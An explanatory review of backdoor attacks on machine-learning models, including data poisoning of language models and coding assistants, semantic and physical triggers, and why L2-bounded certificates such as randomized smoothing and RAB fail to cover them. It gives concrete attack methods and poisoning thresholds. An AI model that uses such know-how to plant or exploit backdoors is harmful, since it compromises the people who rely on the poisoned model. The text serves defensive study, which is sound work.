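# Semantic backdoor triggers and the limits of norm-bounded robustness certificates

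## What is a backdoor, and what does a robustness certificate promise?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a feature chosen by an attacker. The model works as its owner expects on every other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually create a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding, altering or relabelling some of the training examples. The earliest work used small fixed marks as triggers, such as a few bright pixels in the corner of an image. Later work used semantic triggers, which are meaningful features, such as the colour of a car, that can occur in unaltered inputs.

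A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model's prediction stays the same under every change in a stated set. The best-developed certificates cover all changes below a given numerical size. Whether such a certificate helps against a backdoor depends on how large the trigger is by that measure, and on whether the certificate covers changes to the input or to the training data.

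### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built what is now the standard example of a backdoor, a traffic-sign detector that classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it has a yellow sticker on it. They used 8,612 labelled photographs of US signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They pasted a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of some photographs and relabelled the stickered stop signs as speed limits. A detector trained on the mixture learned to classify signs and also to associate the square with speed limits. The square is a patch trigger, a fixed pattern of pixels (or, in text, of tokens) added to an input. Stop signs are the victim class and speed-limit signs are the target class.

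Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attacker wants it to stay high so that the owner accepts the model. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. The backdoored detector had an average clean accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and it misclassified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Stickers showing a bomb or a flower had slightly higher success rates, 94.2% and 93.7%. Gu and his co-authors stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

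On speed-limit signs without any sticker, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the yellow-square detector and to 76.3% in the bomb detector. The averages don't show this drop, but an owner who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

### Where the attacker stands

An attacker can supply data, supply training code, or train the model.

Supplying data takes the least access, because developers collect much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch on text that included poisoned documents. Every model trained with 250 of these documents learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 documents were too few for the attack to work. The 250 documents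 made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make attacks on large models impractical.

It is less clear how long such a backdoor lasts. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a more persistent case from researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and the AI company Anthropic. They poisoned 0.1% of a model's initial training text, then turned the model into a command-line assistant using only clean data, and the backdoor survived. Its attack success rate was 92.7%, but the researchers drew 32 answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the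 attacker's command. If the draws are independent, the average rate for a single answer could be as low as about 8%. Attack success rates can be compared only between studies that count successes the same way.

An attacker who supplies code can plant a backdoor without ever seeing the training data. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered the code that computes the loss, the number that training minimizes. Their code created poisoned examples during training and added a hidden second task to the model's ordinary one. One of their models counted the faces in a photograph but identified particular people instead when the trigger was present. Developers who trust their data and train on their own machines are still vulnerable to this attack if they borrow code without reading it.

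An attacker has the most power when they train the model, either as a contractor or as the publisher of a model that others download. In their survey *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) compare third-party data, third-party training platforms and third-party models, and find that the attacker's powers grow in that order while the defender's shrink. Users who receive only data can clean it, but those who receive a finished model may have no training data to inspect. Retraining does not necessarily help. When Gu and colleagues retrained the later layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign detector on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

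*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding assistants to run an attacker's code. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a method that plants a backdoor through small edits to a finished model, with no retraining.

The attacker also needs the trigger to appear in the model's inputs once it is in use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that requires control over both training and test data. The sticker requires control over test data because somebody has to put it on the sign, but a semantic trigger does not, since some inputs already contain it.

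### The size of a change

To a computer a greyscale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, often running from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A change to the image is a list of differences, and a norm boils that list down to a single size. Certificates mostly use three norms:

- **L0** counts the pixels that change.
- **L2** is the straight-line distance: square each difference, add up the squares and take the square root.
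- **L-infinity** is the largest difference at any one pixel.

Take an image of three pixels and raise the second by 30 while lowering the third by 40. Two pixels have changed, so the L0 size is 2. The L2 size is √(30² + 40²) = 50, and the L-infinity size is 40. Other changes come out in a different order under each norm:

| Change to the three pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, +30, −40) | 2 | 50 | 40 |
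| (+5, +5, +5) | 3 | 8.7 | 5 |
| (0, 0, +200) | 1 | 200 | 200 |

A faint tint over the whole image is the largest of these changes by L0 and the smallest by the other two norms, while a single bright dot is the smallest by L0 and the largest by the other two. A norm ball is the set of all images within a fixed distance of a given image, so the choice of norm determines which changes fall inside the ball.

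Papers on certificates usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an L2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. By the same arithmetic, a sticker that turns 100 black pixels white has an L2 size of 10.

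### Tests and proofs

An empirical defence is one that has survived the attacks people have tried on it. This is weak evidence that it is robust, because a better attack may still break it. Most of the history of such defences concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, even though nobody tampered with its training. NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences with attacks adapted to them.

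A certificate holds for every change in the stated set, including changes nobody has thought of yet, so it does not depend on anyone's skill at attacking. *RRISE* (2026) says the guarantee covers any perturbation within the radius, "no matter its source". The certificate gives no assurance about changes outside the set.

A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a wrong prediction can also be certified. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's prediction is both correct and certified out to a given radius. Most methods are also conservative, meaning they may fail to certify a safe input, so a missing certificate does not prove a weakness. Li and colleagues judge that certified backdoor defences generally do worse in practice than empirical ones, because real attacks usually violate the assumptions behind the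 proofs.

### Randomized smoothing

Proving anything directly about a large neural network is hard. In 2019, exact methods worked only on networks of moderate size, far smaller than realistic photographs required. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box and taking a vote. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f returns most often when random noise is added to the input. Lecuyer and colleagues first used the idea for certificates, and Cohen and colleagues worked out the exact certified radius for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

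1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel of every copy. The standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise.
2. Run f on the copies and count the votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick out the leading class and another 100,000 to measure its share.
3. Turn the counts into cautious bounds: a lower bound pA on the probability of the leading class, and an upper bound pB on the probability of the runner-up. A simple choice is pB = 1 − pA. If pA is not above one half, abstain.
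4. Compute the certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It equals 0 for a probability of one half and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies of a stop sign yield pA = 0.9 for "stop" and pB = 0.1 for "speed limit". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No change to the photograph with an L2 size below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's prediction. The certificate therefore covers a change of 163 levels at a single pixel, or 16 levels at each of 100 pixels. Because the bounds come from a sample, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at no more than 0.1%.

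This works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues consider every classifier consistent with the observed votes and find the one whose leading class would lose the most votes from the shift. With two classes, this worst case has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the change. For that classifier, a change of L2 size d lowers the leading class's share from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ turns positions back into probabilities. In the stop-sign case, a change of size 0.3 could cut the share for "stop" from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 could cut it to about half, where "stop" loses its majority.

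The radius R cannot be improved from the votes alone, because for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same bounds would give a different answer. The set that Gaussian smoothing certifies is therefore exactly an L2 ball. Its shape comes from the noise, not from any attempt to match the changes an attacker might make.

The method can certify only small radii. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is at most about 4σ, which is 2.0 in the example. More noise raises this limit but also obscures the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the 2019 classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. The noise needed for the larger radius cut ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

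Newer methods do better on both counts. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which passes the noise through a locally linear version of the network, reports nearly ten times faster certification. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy at radius 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. That radius is measured in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences, so the results are not comparable with the L2 figures above. The guarantee still applies to a norm ball around a test input.

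### Changes to the input and changes to the training data

The proof behind randomized smoothing requires no assumption about f, so it also applies when f contains a backdoor. If we smoothed the backdoored sign detector, a clean stop sign might be classified as "stop" with a certified radius of 0.64. That certificate would be correct, and it would even guarantee that no trigger smaller than 0.64 could change the answer. But a sticker of size 10 lies far outside that radius, and the sign with the sticker might well be certified as "speed limit".

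Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, make the distinction precise by writing a classifier as a function h(x, D) of the test input x and the training set D. Cohen's certificate holds D fixed and guarantees that the answer survives small changes to x. A certificate against poisoning must guarantee that the answer survives changes to D. This needs a different construction, so Weber and colleagues add noise to the training sets as well as the test input. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) instead uses optimization to provide the same kind of guarantee for ordinary, unmodified training.

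Protecting a model against altered test inputs does not protect it against altered training data. For example, a certified radius of 0.64 around an image of a stop sign does not limit how many training photographs an attacker has relabelled. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) made imperceptible changes to training images, left every label correct, and cut the average certified radius of the class they attacked by more than 30%, even though the victim had used training methods designed to produce large radii. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises several experiments in which hardening a model against adversarial examples sometimes made it easier to backdoor.

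## What counts as a semantic trigger, and how reliably do such triggers work?

Researchers agree that a semantic trigger is a meaningful feature that can occur in unaltered inputs. They disagree about whether sunglasses count, whether the attacker may alter the training images, and whether the triggering inputs must belong to the model's task.

### Where the definitions disagree

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) gave the first account of semantic backdoors in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, defining them as backdoors that work on unmodified digital inputs. Only the image file has to be unmodified, so an attacker can still change the scene in front of the camera. The trigger can therefore be a feature that occurs naturally, such as a car colour, or one that only the attacker can supply, such as a special hat or pair of glasses. In one of their examples, a car's road-sign reader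 mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. The backdoor saves the attacker from having to alter hundreds of billboards to get this effect.

Two years later, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov defined semantic triggers more narrowly. Their definition compares X, the set of natural inputs to a task, with X*, the set of inputs that activate the backdoor. With a patch trigger, the attacker makes the triggering inputs by adding something to natural ones, so the two sets do not overlap (X* ∩ X = ∅). With a semantic trigger, the triggering inputs already lie in X. The two authors grouped physical objects with patches, so the special glasses that had counted as semantic in 2018 no longer did. But whether a pair of glasses is semantic under this definition depends on whether X already contains photographs of people wearing it. Many natural photographs show ordinary sunglasses, though there may be none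 of glasses that only the attacker owns.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, describe a backdoor attack by its target class t, its key k (the trigger feature) and a function G that produces the triggering inputs. The attack is semantic if k is a natural feature and G only selects existing inputs that share it, without modifying them. The attacker then changes the labels of those inputs. This definition is stricter in one respect than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 2020 definition, which lets the attacker manufacture training examples as long as the inputs at test time are unmodified. Sun and colleagues' definition excludes any attack that edits or combines training images.

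Under the definition in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025), the attacker adds natural images from outside the task to the training data, all labelled with the target class. A classifier for ten kinds of vehicle and animal might learn to label flowers as ships. There is no victim class, because a flower has no correct label among the ten. Taken literally, this definition conflicts with Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's. They require the triggering inputs to lie inside the task's natural input space, as a green car does when the task is recognising cars, while Berta and colleagues expect an attacker to pick images with little or no overlap with that space. In practice, Berta and colleagues are less strict, since they cite green cars as an example of a semantic trigger and accept that a physical object could count as a special case.

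Surveys have not settled what counts as a semantic trigger. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, sort triggers into patches, blended patterns, semantic attributes and transformations of the whole image. They list sunglasses and T-shirts under patches, but a well-known attack with eyeglass frames under both patches and semantic triggers.

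The broad 2018 usage of "semantic trigger" is the most useful for judging certificates, because a certificate covers a set of changes to an image or a dataset. The proof does not depend on whether the sunglasses in a photograph belong to an attacker or a passer-by.

### Who has to act, and how much of the image differs

Semantic triggers differ in whether someone has to act at inference time to activate them, and in how much of the image they take up. When the trigger is a car's green colour, nobody has altered the photograph, so the trigger's size can only mean the difference between that photograph and an imagined one of the same car in another colour.

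| Kind of trigger | Example | Who must act when the model is in use | How much of the image differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, for comparison | Yellow square on a stop sign | Someone who sticks it on | A small area |
| Rare attribute | Green car | Nobody | Most of the object |
| Worn object | Sunglasses, bandana, earrings | The wearer | From a few pixels to much of the face |
| Co-occurring object | Jeans next to a skateboard | Nobody, or someone who places the object | The area of the added object |
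| Whole-image condition | Poor lighting, bad weather, rotation | Nobody for light and weather; someone must turn the camera or the file for rotation | Nearly every pixel |

If a semantic trigger, such as a green car, can appear without anyone deliberately adding it to the scene, the attacker needs no access to the camera or the scene. But the attacker also cannot control when the backdoor activates, because any stranger's green car will activate it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker who wants full control should choose a feature that does not occur naturally.

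Triggers that change the whole image are the least like a patch. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that attackers have used rotation against object detectors and changes of colour or geometry against face verification. A rotated photograph of a dog shows the same dog, though almost every pixel has a new value. Some of these triggers are only loosely semantic, since a slight warp of the image has no meaning that a person would name.

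### Green cars and other features already in the data

The simplest way to obtain a semantic trigger is to find one in the dataset. Bagdasaryan and colleagues searched CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cars and birds. They found 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of walls with vertical stripes, and tried to make a model classify each group as birds.

The experiment used federated learning, where many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. Ten of the 100 simulated participants took part in each round. One attacker held all the images with the trigger. The attacker trained on the relabelled cars and ordinary images, then scaled up the resulting update so that its effect would remain after averaging.

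A single scaled-up update raised the attack success rate to almost 100% in one round and left accuracy on the main task unchanged. The success rate then declined gradually as the other participants kept training. Ordinary data poisoning, without the scaling, could not plant the backdoor in one round. Striped walls worked better as a trigger than green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars resemble the other participants' images more closely, so those participants' updates overwrite the backdoor sooner.

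The success rate of almost 100% comes from very little test material. For each trigger, the experimenters held back three images and measured success on 1,000 random crops and rotations of them. The model clearly recognised new views of three cars, but it is less clear how well it would have done on a green car of a different make in a different street.

Sun and colleagues provide broader evidence. To test a defence, they trained 14 backdoored networks on six datasets, along with seven clean networks for comparison. They chose each trigger by hand, relabelled every training image that contained it, and trained the network in the ordinary centralized way. The five datasets other than CIFAR-10 contain German traffic signs, greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M), American Sign Language signs for letters, and 101 kinds of object (Caltech101).

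| Dataset and network | Images with the trigger | Target class | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy of the clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Green cars | Frog | 100% | 85% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Cars before a striped wall | Truck | 100% | 86% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Green cars | Frog | 100% | 87% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Cars before a striped wall | Truck | 83% | 88% | 89% |
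| Traffic signs | "Turn left" on a dark background | 20 km/h limit | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Traffic signs | "Keep left" on a dark background | End of speed limit | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | T-shirts with horizontal stripes | Pullover | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plaid shirts | Coat | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST-M | Digit 8 on blue | Digit 3 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| MNIST-M | Digit 2 on black | Digit 3 | 100% | 95% | 99% |
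| Sign language | Letter A in good light | Letter E | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sign language | Letter Z in poor light | Letter L | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caltech101 | Black-and-white brains | Garfield | 100% | 83% | 85% |
| Caltech101 | Kangaroos on grass | Face | 100% | 82% | 85% |

The triggers range from the pattern on a shirt to the light in a room. Their success rates average 97%, and clean accuracy is on average about one percentage point lower than in the matching clean networks. The largest drop is four points, for the digit 2 on black.

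The only weak result is for the striped wall, which worked 83% of the time in the larger CIFAR-10 network but every time in the smaller one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found only 12 images with this trigger in the dataset, so one or two misses could explain the gap unless Sun and colleagues enlarged their test set.

In all 14 attacks, the trigger applies to a single victim class. For example, the network must learn to classify green cars as frogs without classifying everything green as a frog. Sun and colleagues describe neurons for "green" and neurons for "wheels" as contributing jointly to the wrong class. The network needs both features for normal classification, and the attacker adds only the link between their combination and "frog".

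### Why the trigger has to be rare

The model owner's test images don't reveal a patch trigger, because none of them contains the patch. A semantic trigger does occur in ordinary test images, and each successful attack on one of them is a classification error that the owner can measure. If a share p of the test images contain the trigger and belong to a class other than the target, and the attack succeeds on a share s of those, the overall error rate is at least p × s.

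Green cars are too rare to raise the error rate much. If 30 images in 60,000 contain the trigger and the attack always succeeds, the error rate rises by at most 0.05 percentage points. The green cars themselves therefore cannot explain the loss of two or three points in Sun and colleagues' networks, which must come from some side effect of the attack or from chance differences in training. If one image in ten contained the trigger and the attack succeeded 97% of the time, the model would get at least 9.7% of the test images wrong, and the owner would probably notice.

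Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make the same point in general terms. The honest task and the attacker's task assign different labels to the same inputs, so a model can do well at both only if those inputs are a small fraction of the total. Measuring accuracy only on images without the trigger hides the resulting loss of accuracy. Accuracy on trigger-free images matches accuracy on the owner's ordinary test set for patches but not for semantic triggers, where the gap widens as the trigger becomes more common.

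A feature can be common within its class and still be rare in the dataset. A kangaroo on grass is not unusual, but kangaroos are only one of 101 classes in Caltech101. Restricting the attack to one victim class keeps the drop in overall accuracy small, though an owner who checked accuracy on kangaroos separately would be more likely to notice the attack.

Rarity also makes the attack harder, because the model needs enough examples to learn from. Wang and colleagues argue that attacks using existing images have remained little studied because the dataset limits the number and variety of poisoned images.

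Berta and colleagues avoided the conflict between the two tasks by taking the trigger images from outside the ordinary task's dataset. For CIFAR-10, they gave one of the ten labels to images from a group of classes in CIFAR-100, a related dataset. For Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they did the same with an ImageNet class outside the subset. The poisoned networks were as accurate as clean ones on the ordinary task, and their attack success rate was close to their accuracy. Clean networks assigned the same trigger images to the target class only at the rate expected by chance.

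The success rates were 92%, 84% and 78% in three other types of network, whose ordinary accuracy was 96%, 90% and 82% respectively. The lower success rates seem to reflect weaker networks more than a weaker trigger.

These backdoors were not very precise, however. Berta and colleagues also showed the networks foreign images unrelated to the backdoor. In many cases the networks assigned those to the poisoned class too, almost as if it were a general category for anything unfamiliar. An attacker who wanted a model to classify flowers as ships might find that it classified many other things as ships as well. This would make the backdoor easier to trigger by accident, and perhaps easier to discover.

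### Objects that people wear

When a dataset contains no suitable trigger, the attacker can photograph one. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers with and without seven objects from ordinary shops. They trained three types of face-recognition network to identify the volunteers. A quarter of the training images showed people wearing the trigger and were labelled as the person the attacker wanted the network to name. Without a backdoor, the networks were 99% to 100% accurate.

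| Trigger | VGG16: success (clean accuracy) | DenseNet: success (clean accuracy) | ResNet50: success (clean accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
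| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

Sunglasses activated the backdoor nearly every time and barely reduced clean accuracy. Stickers and tattoos reduced clean accuracy by between seven and ten points on two of the three networks, although the 2020 paper describes the effect as negligible for every trigger but the earrings. That description is fair for the third network, VGG16.

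Earrings were a poor trigger in all three networks. Wenger and her co-authors traced the failure to position. Face-recognition networks rely on the middle of the face and give little weight to its edges, where earrings hang. When the researchers used image editing to move the earrings onto the face, the success rate in VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved sunglasses off the face, it fell from 99% to 81%, and for bandanas it fell from 98% to 72%. Size does not explain the earrings' failure, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well.

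The attack's success rates levelled off only when 15% to 25% of the training images were poisoned, a much larger share than the 250 documents that were enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' language models. The dataset was also small, with images of only ten people. A second experiment tested a weaker attacker, who supplied images of 10 of the 75 people and poisoned a quarter of those images. Sunglasses, bandanas and tattoos still worked at least 97% of the time, but success fell to 85% for dot stickers and 68% for white tape.

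Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report a physical trigger on a much larger task, ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They trained a network to label pictures containing a small toy robot as hens. The backdoor accuracy was 99%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. During training, their code drew the toy only as a few green and yellow rectangles. They tested the real toy in photographs taken at a zoo.

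### Objects that happen to appear together

Photographing volunteers is slow, so Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, looked for triggers in existing photographs, most of which show more than one thing. If a collection contains many pictures of guitars and some of them also show jeans, an attacker can relabel the ones with jeans and leave the rest alone. The attacker doesn't have to take or edit any pictures, so the method satisfies even Sun and colleagues' strict definition.

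It is hard to find an object that appears often enough and alongside enough different things. The researchers drew a network diagram of the dataset, with a point for each kind of object and a line between any two that appear together, and looked for objects near the centre. They kept only those neighbours of each candidate that rarely appear with one another, since otherwise the model might associate the wrong object with the target class.

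In Open Images, a large collection of photographs with object labels verified by people, the search found wheels, jeans and chairs. With 20% of the training images poisoned, these three triggers had an average success rate of 68%, and clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. Without the step that removes overlapping classes, the success rate was 63% and clean accuracy was 58%. The jeans trigger had success rates between 61% and 75% in four types of network.

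These are the weakest results of any study here that used unaltered photographs. One likely reason is that jeans vary far more than a single pair of sunglasses, since they may be blue or black and may be half hidden behind a motorcycle. The trigger also had to work across a group of victim classes, not just one. The high figures in Sun and colleagues' table may be partly due to the choice of narrow, uniform features in small images.

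Wenger et al. also excluded some of the candidate triggers that appear with the most other objects. Human eyes, hands and faces appear with almost everything, which makes them easy for a model to learn as triggers, but they also appear in so many ordinary images that they would activate the backdoor by accident.

### Combined and edited images

A trigger can also be a combination of things that are harmless separately. Lin and colleagues introduced this composite attack in 2020. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes a version for CIFAR-10, in which the model classifies a picture containing both an airplane and a car as a bird. The attacker creates the training examples with a program that merges two pictures into one.

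Sun and colleagues exclude the composite attack from the semantic category because of that merging step, so their objection concerns only how the attacker makes the training data. A real photograph can show a car parked beside an airplane, so such a trigger could lie inside the natural input space, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov require. The green-car attack is similar, but it combines a colour with an object rather than two objects.

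Image-editing models have since made it much easier to produce training examples. In 2023, Wang and colleagues automated the whole process, using a language model to suggest an object that would suit the dataset, an image generator to add it to each picture, and a model that processes both images and text to check that the result looks natural. In their main illustration, a red flower appears next to a dog. Each flower differs a little in shape and position, so defenders have no fixed pixel pattern to find. They report that the trigger still worked after blurring, and that a real red flower in front of the camera could activate the backdoor.

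Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) applied this approach to federated learning in *Beyond Corner Patches*. They used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to faces and trained a hair-colour classifier to answer "black" whenever sunglasses were present. In a traffic-sign task, they added a small blue cap above stop signs. Two of the eight participants were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. The server combined their updates either by plain averaging or by one of four methods designed to discount or discard suspicious updates.

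On traffic signs, the attack succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases under four of the five methods and in 90% under the fifth. Faces were harder to attack, with success rates of 60% to 88% in one type of network and 78% to 95% in another. The lowest rate, 60%, came under FLAME, a method designed specifically to stop backdoors. Clean accuracy sometimes suffered too. Under one filtering method, it was 79.5% on faces, compared with 87.5% when only the six honest participants took part.

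The comparison with the honest participants is imperfect because the malicious ones also contribute ordinary images. In one case the attacked model was about six points more accurate than the honest one. Planting a backdoor is also easier when a quarter of the participants are malicious than when only one in a hundred is, as in the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

Herath and colleagues used different people and signs in their training and test images, but they made the triggers in both with the same editing model. The networks may partly have learned to recognise how this model draws sunglasses, and the success rate could be lower for somebody wearing a real pair. Older face-recognition experiments by Wenger and colleagues provide some evidence against such a drop. They pasted sunglasses and bandanas digitally into the training images, then tested the networks on photographs of people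 wearing real ones. The success rates were similar for the real and the pasted objects.

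## Why do norm-bounded certificates not cover semantic triggers?

A norm-bounded certificate covers changes to an image, or to a set of training images, up to a certain numerical size. Attacks with semantic triggers mostly fall outside it, either because someone changes the image far too much, for example by putting on sunglasses, or because nobody changes any image at all, as when an attacker relabels photographs of green cars. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept that a model certified against small changes is also safe from patch triggers of the same size, but they say that certification is not effective against semantic or physical backdoors. RAB, the certificate that Weber and colleagues designed for poisoned training data, is the easiest example to follow in detail.

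### How RAB certifies a training set

Weber and colleagues extend randomized smoothing from the test image to the training set. The vote is now among many models, each trained on a different noisy copy of the training set:

1. Copy the training set N times and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every image in every copy. Leave the labels as they are.
2. Train one model on each copy.
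3. Give the test image to all N models and count their votes. Each model first adds a fixed noise pattern of its own to the image, because models that have trained only on noisy images do badly on clean ones.
4. Turn the counts into a lower bound pA for the leading class and an upper bound pB for the runner-up, as in ordinary smoothing.

Suppose an attacker has added a pattern δᵢ to each training image i, with δᵢ = 0 for the images left alone. The certificate applies if

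√(Σ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the L2 size of a pattern. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer that it would have given after training on the same images without the patterns. The left side is the L2 size of the attacker's whole change, with all the training images treated as one long list of numbers. If the attacker adds a single pattern δ to r images, the condition becomes

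‖δ‖ < (σ/(2√r))(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

An attacker who poisons four times as many images therefore halves the size of trigger that the certificate covers.

The proof rests on the problem of guessing whether a noisy training set came from the clean data or the poisoned data. The noise blurs the difference, so every method of guessing will sometimes raise a false alarm on clean data or miss a poisoned set. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the method with the fewest misses for any given rate of false alarms. Training a model on the set and checking its label for one test image is also a method of guessing, if the label "frog" counts as the alarm. The share of models that label the image "frog" therefore cannot differ between the two datasets by more than the best method allows.

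With Gaussian noise, the best method's error rates depend only on d/σ, where d is the L2 distance between the two datasets. As in ordinary smoothing, the leading class's share falls to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), and the runner-up's rises to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The leading class stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ, and solving for d gives the condition above.

Weber and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight in the same sense as the bound for a single image, meaning that nobody could certify a larger radius from the votes without knowing more about the training method.

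The certificate compares a classifier trained with the attacker's patterns to one trained without them, on the same test image. If the image shows a stop sign with a sticker, the certificate guarantees that both classifiers give it the same label. It does not guarantee that a sign gets the same label with and without the sticker. If a sticker hid most of the sign, both classifiers might mislabel it, and the certificate would still be correct.

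To reduce computation, Weber and colleagues fine-tuned ready-made models on a small part of each dataset, which for CIFAR-10 was 0.1%, or about 50 images. They trained 1,000 models each for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 200 for Imagenette. Their triggers were a single pixel, a group of four pixels and a faint pattern over the whole image. Each had an L2 size of 0.1, equivalent to changing a single value by about 25 levels out of 255. The last two columns of the table count only triggered images on which the attack had fooled an ordinary model.

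| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, RAB | Triggered images RAB classified correctly | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93% | 93% | 40–41% | 23–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59–61% | 57% | 43% | 24–25% |
| Imagenette | 93–95% | 92% | 30–39% | 9–16% |

An empirical defence that removes training examples with unusual internal representations worked better on MNIST, where 57% to 64% of triggered images were classified correctly, than on CIFAR-10, where 27% to 31% were.

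Even a unanimous vote certifies only a small radius. With 1,000 models, σ = 0.2 and the 0.1% error rate that Weber and colleagues allowed, the largest possible radius for CIFAR-10 is about 0.49. If each trigger has a size of 0.1, a radius of 0.49 covers at most 24 poisoned images.

### Visible changes are too large

With a higher noise level of σ = 1, and with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius for the whole training set is 0.5 × 2.56, or 1.28. If the attacker alters 30 images, the number of green cars in CIFAR-10, an even split leaves 1.28/√30, or about 0.23, for each image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so a change of size 0.23 could alter every value by about one level out of 255, which nobody would notice.

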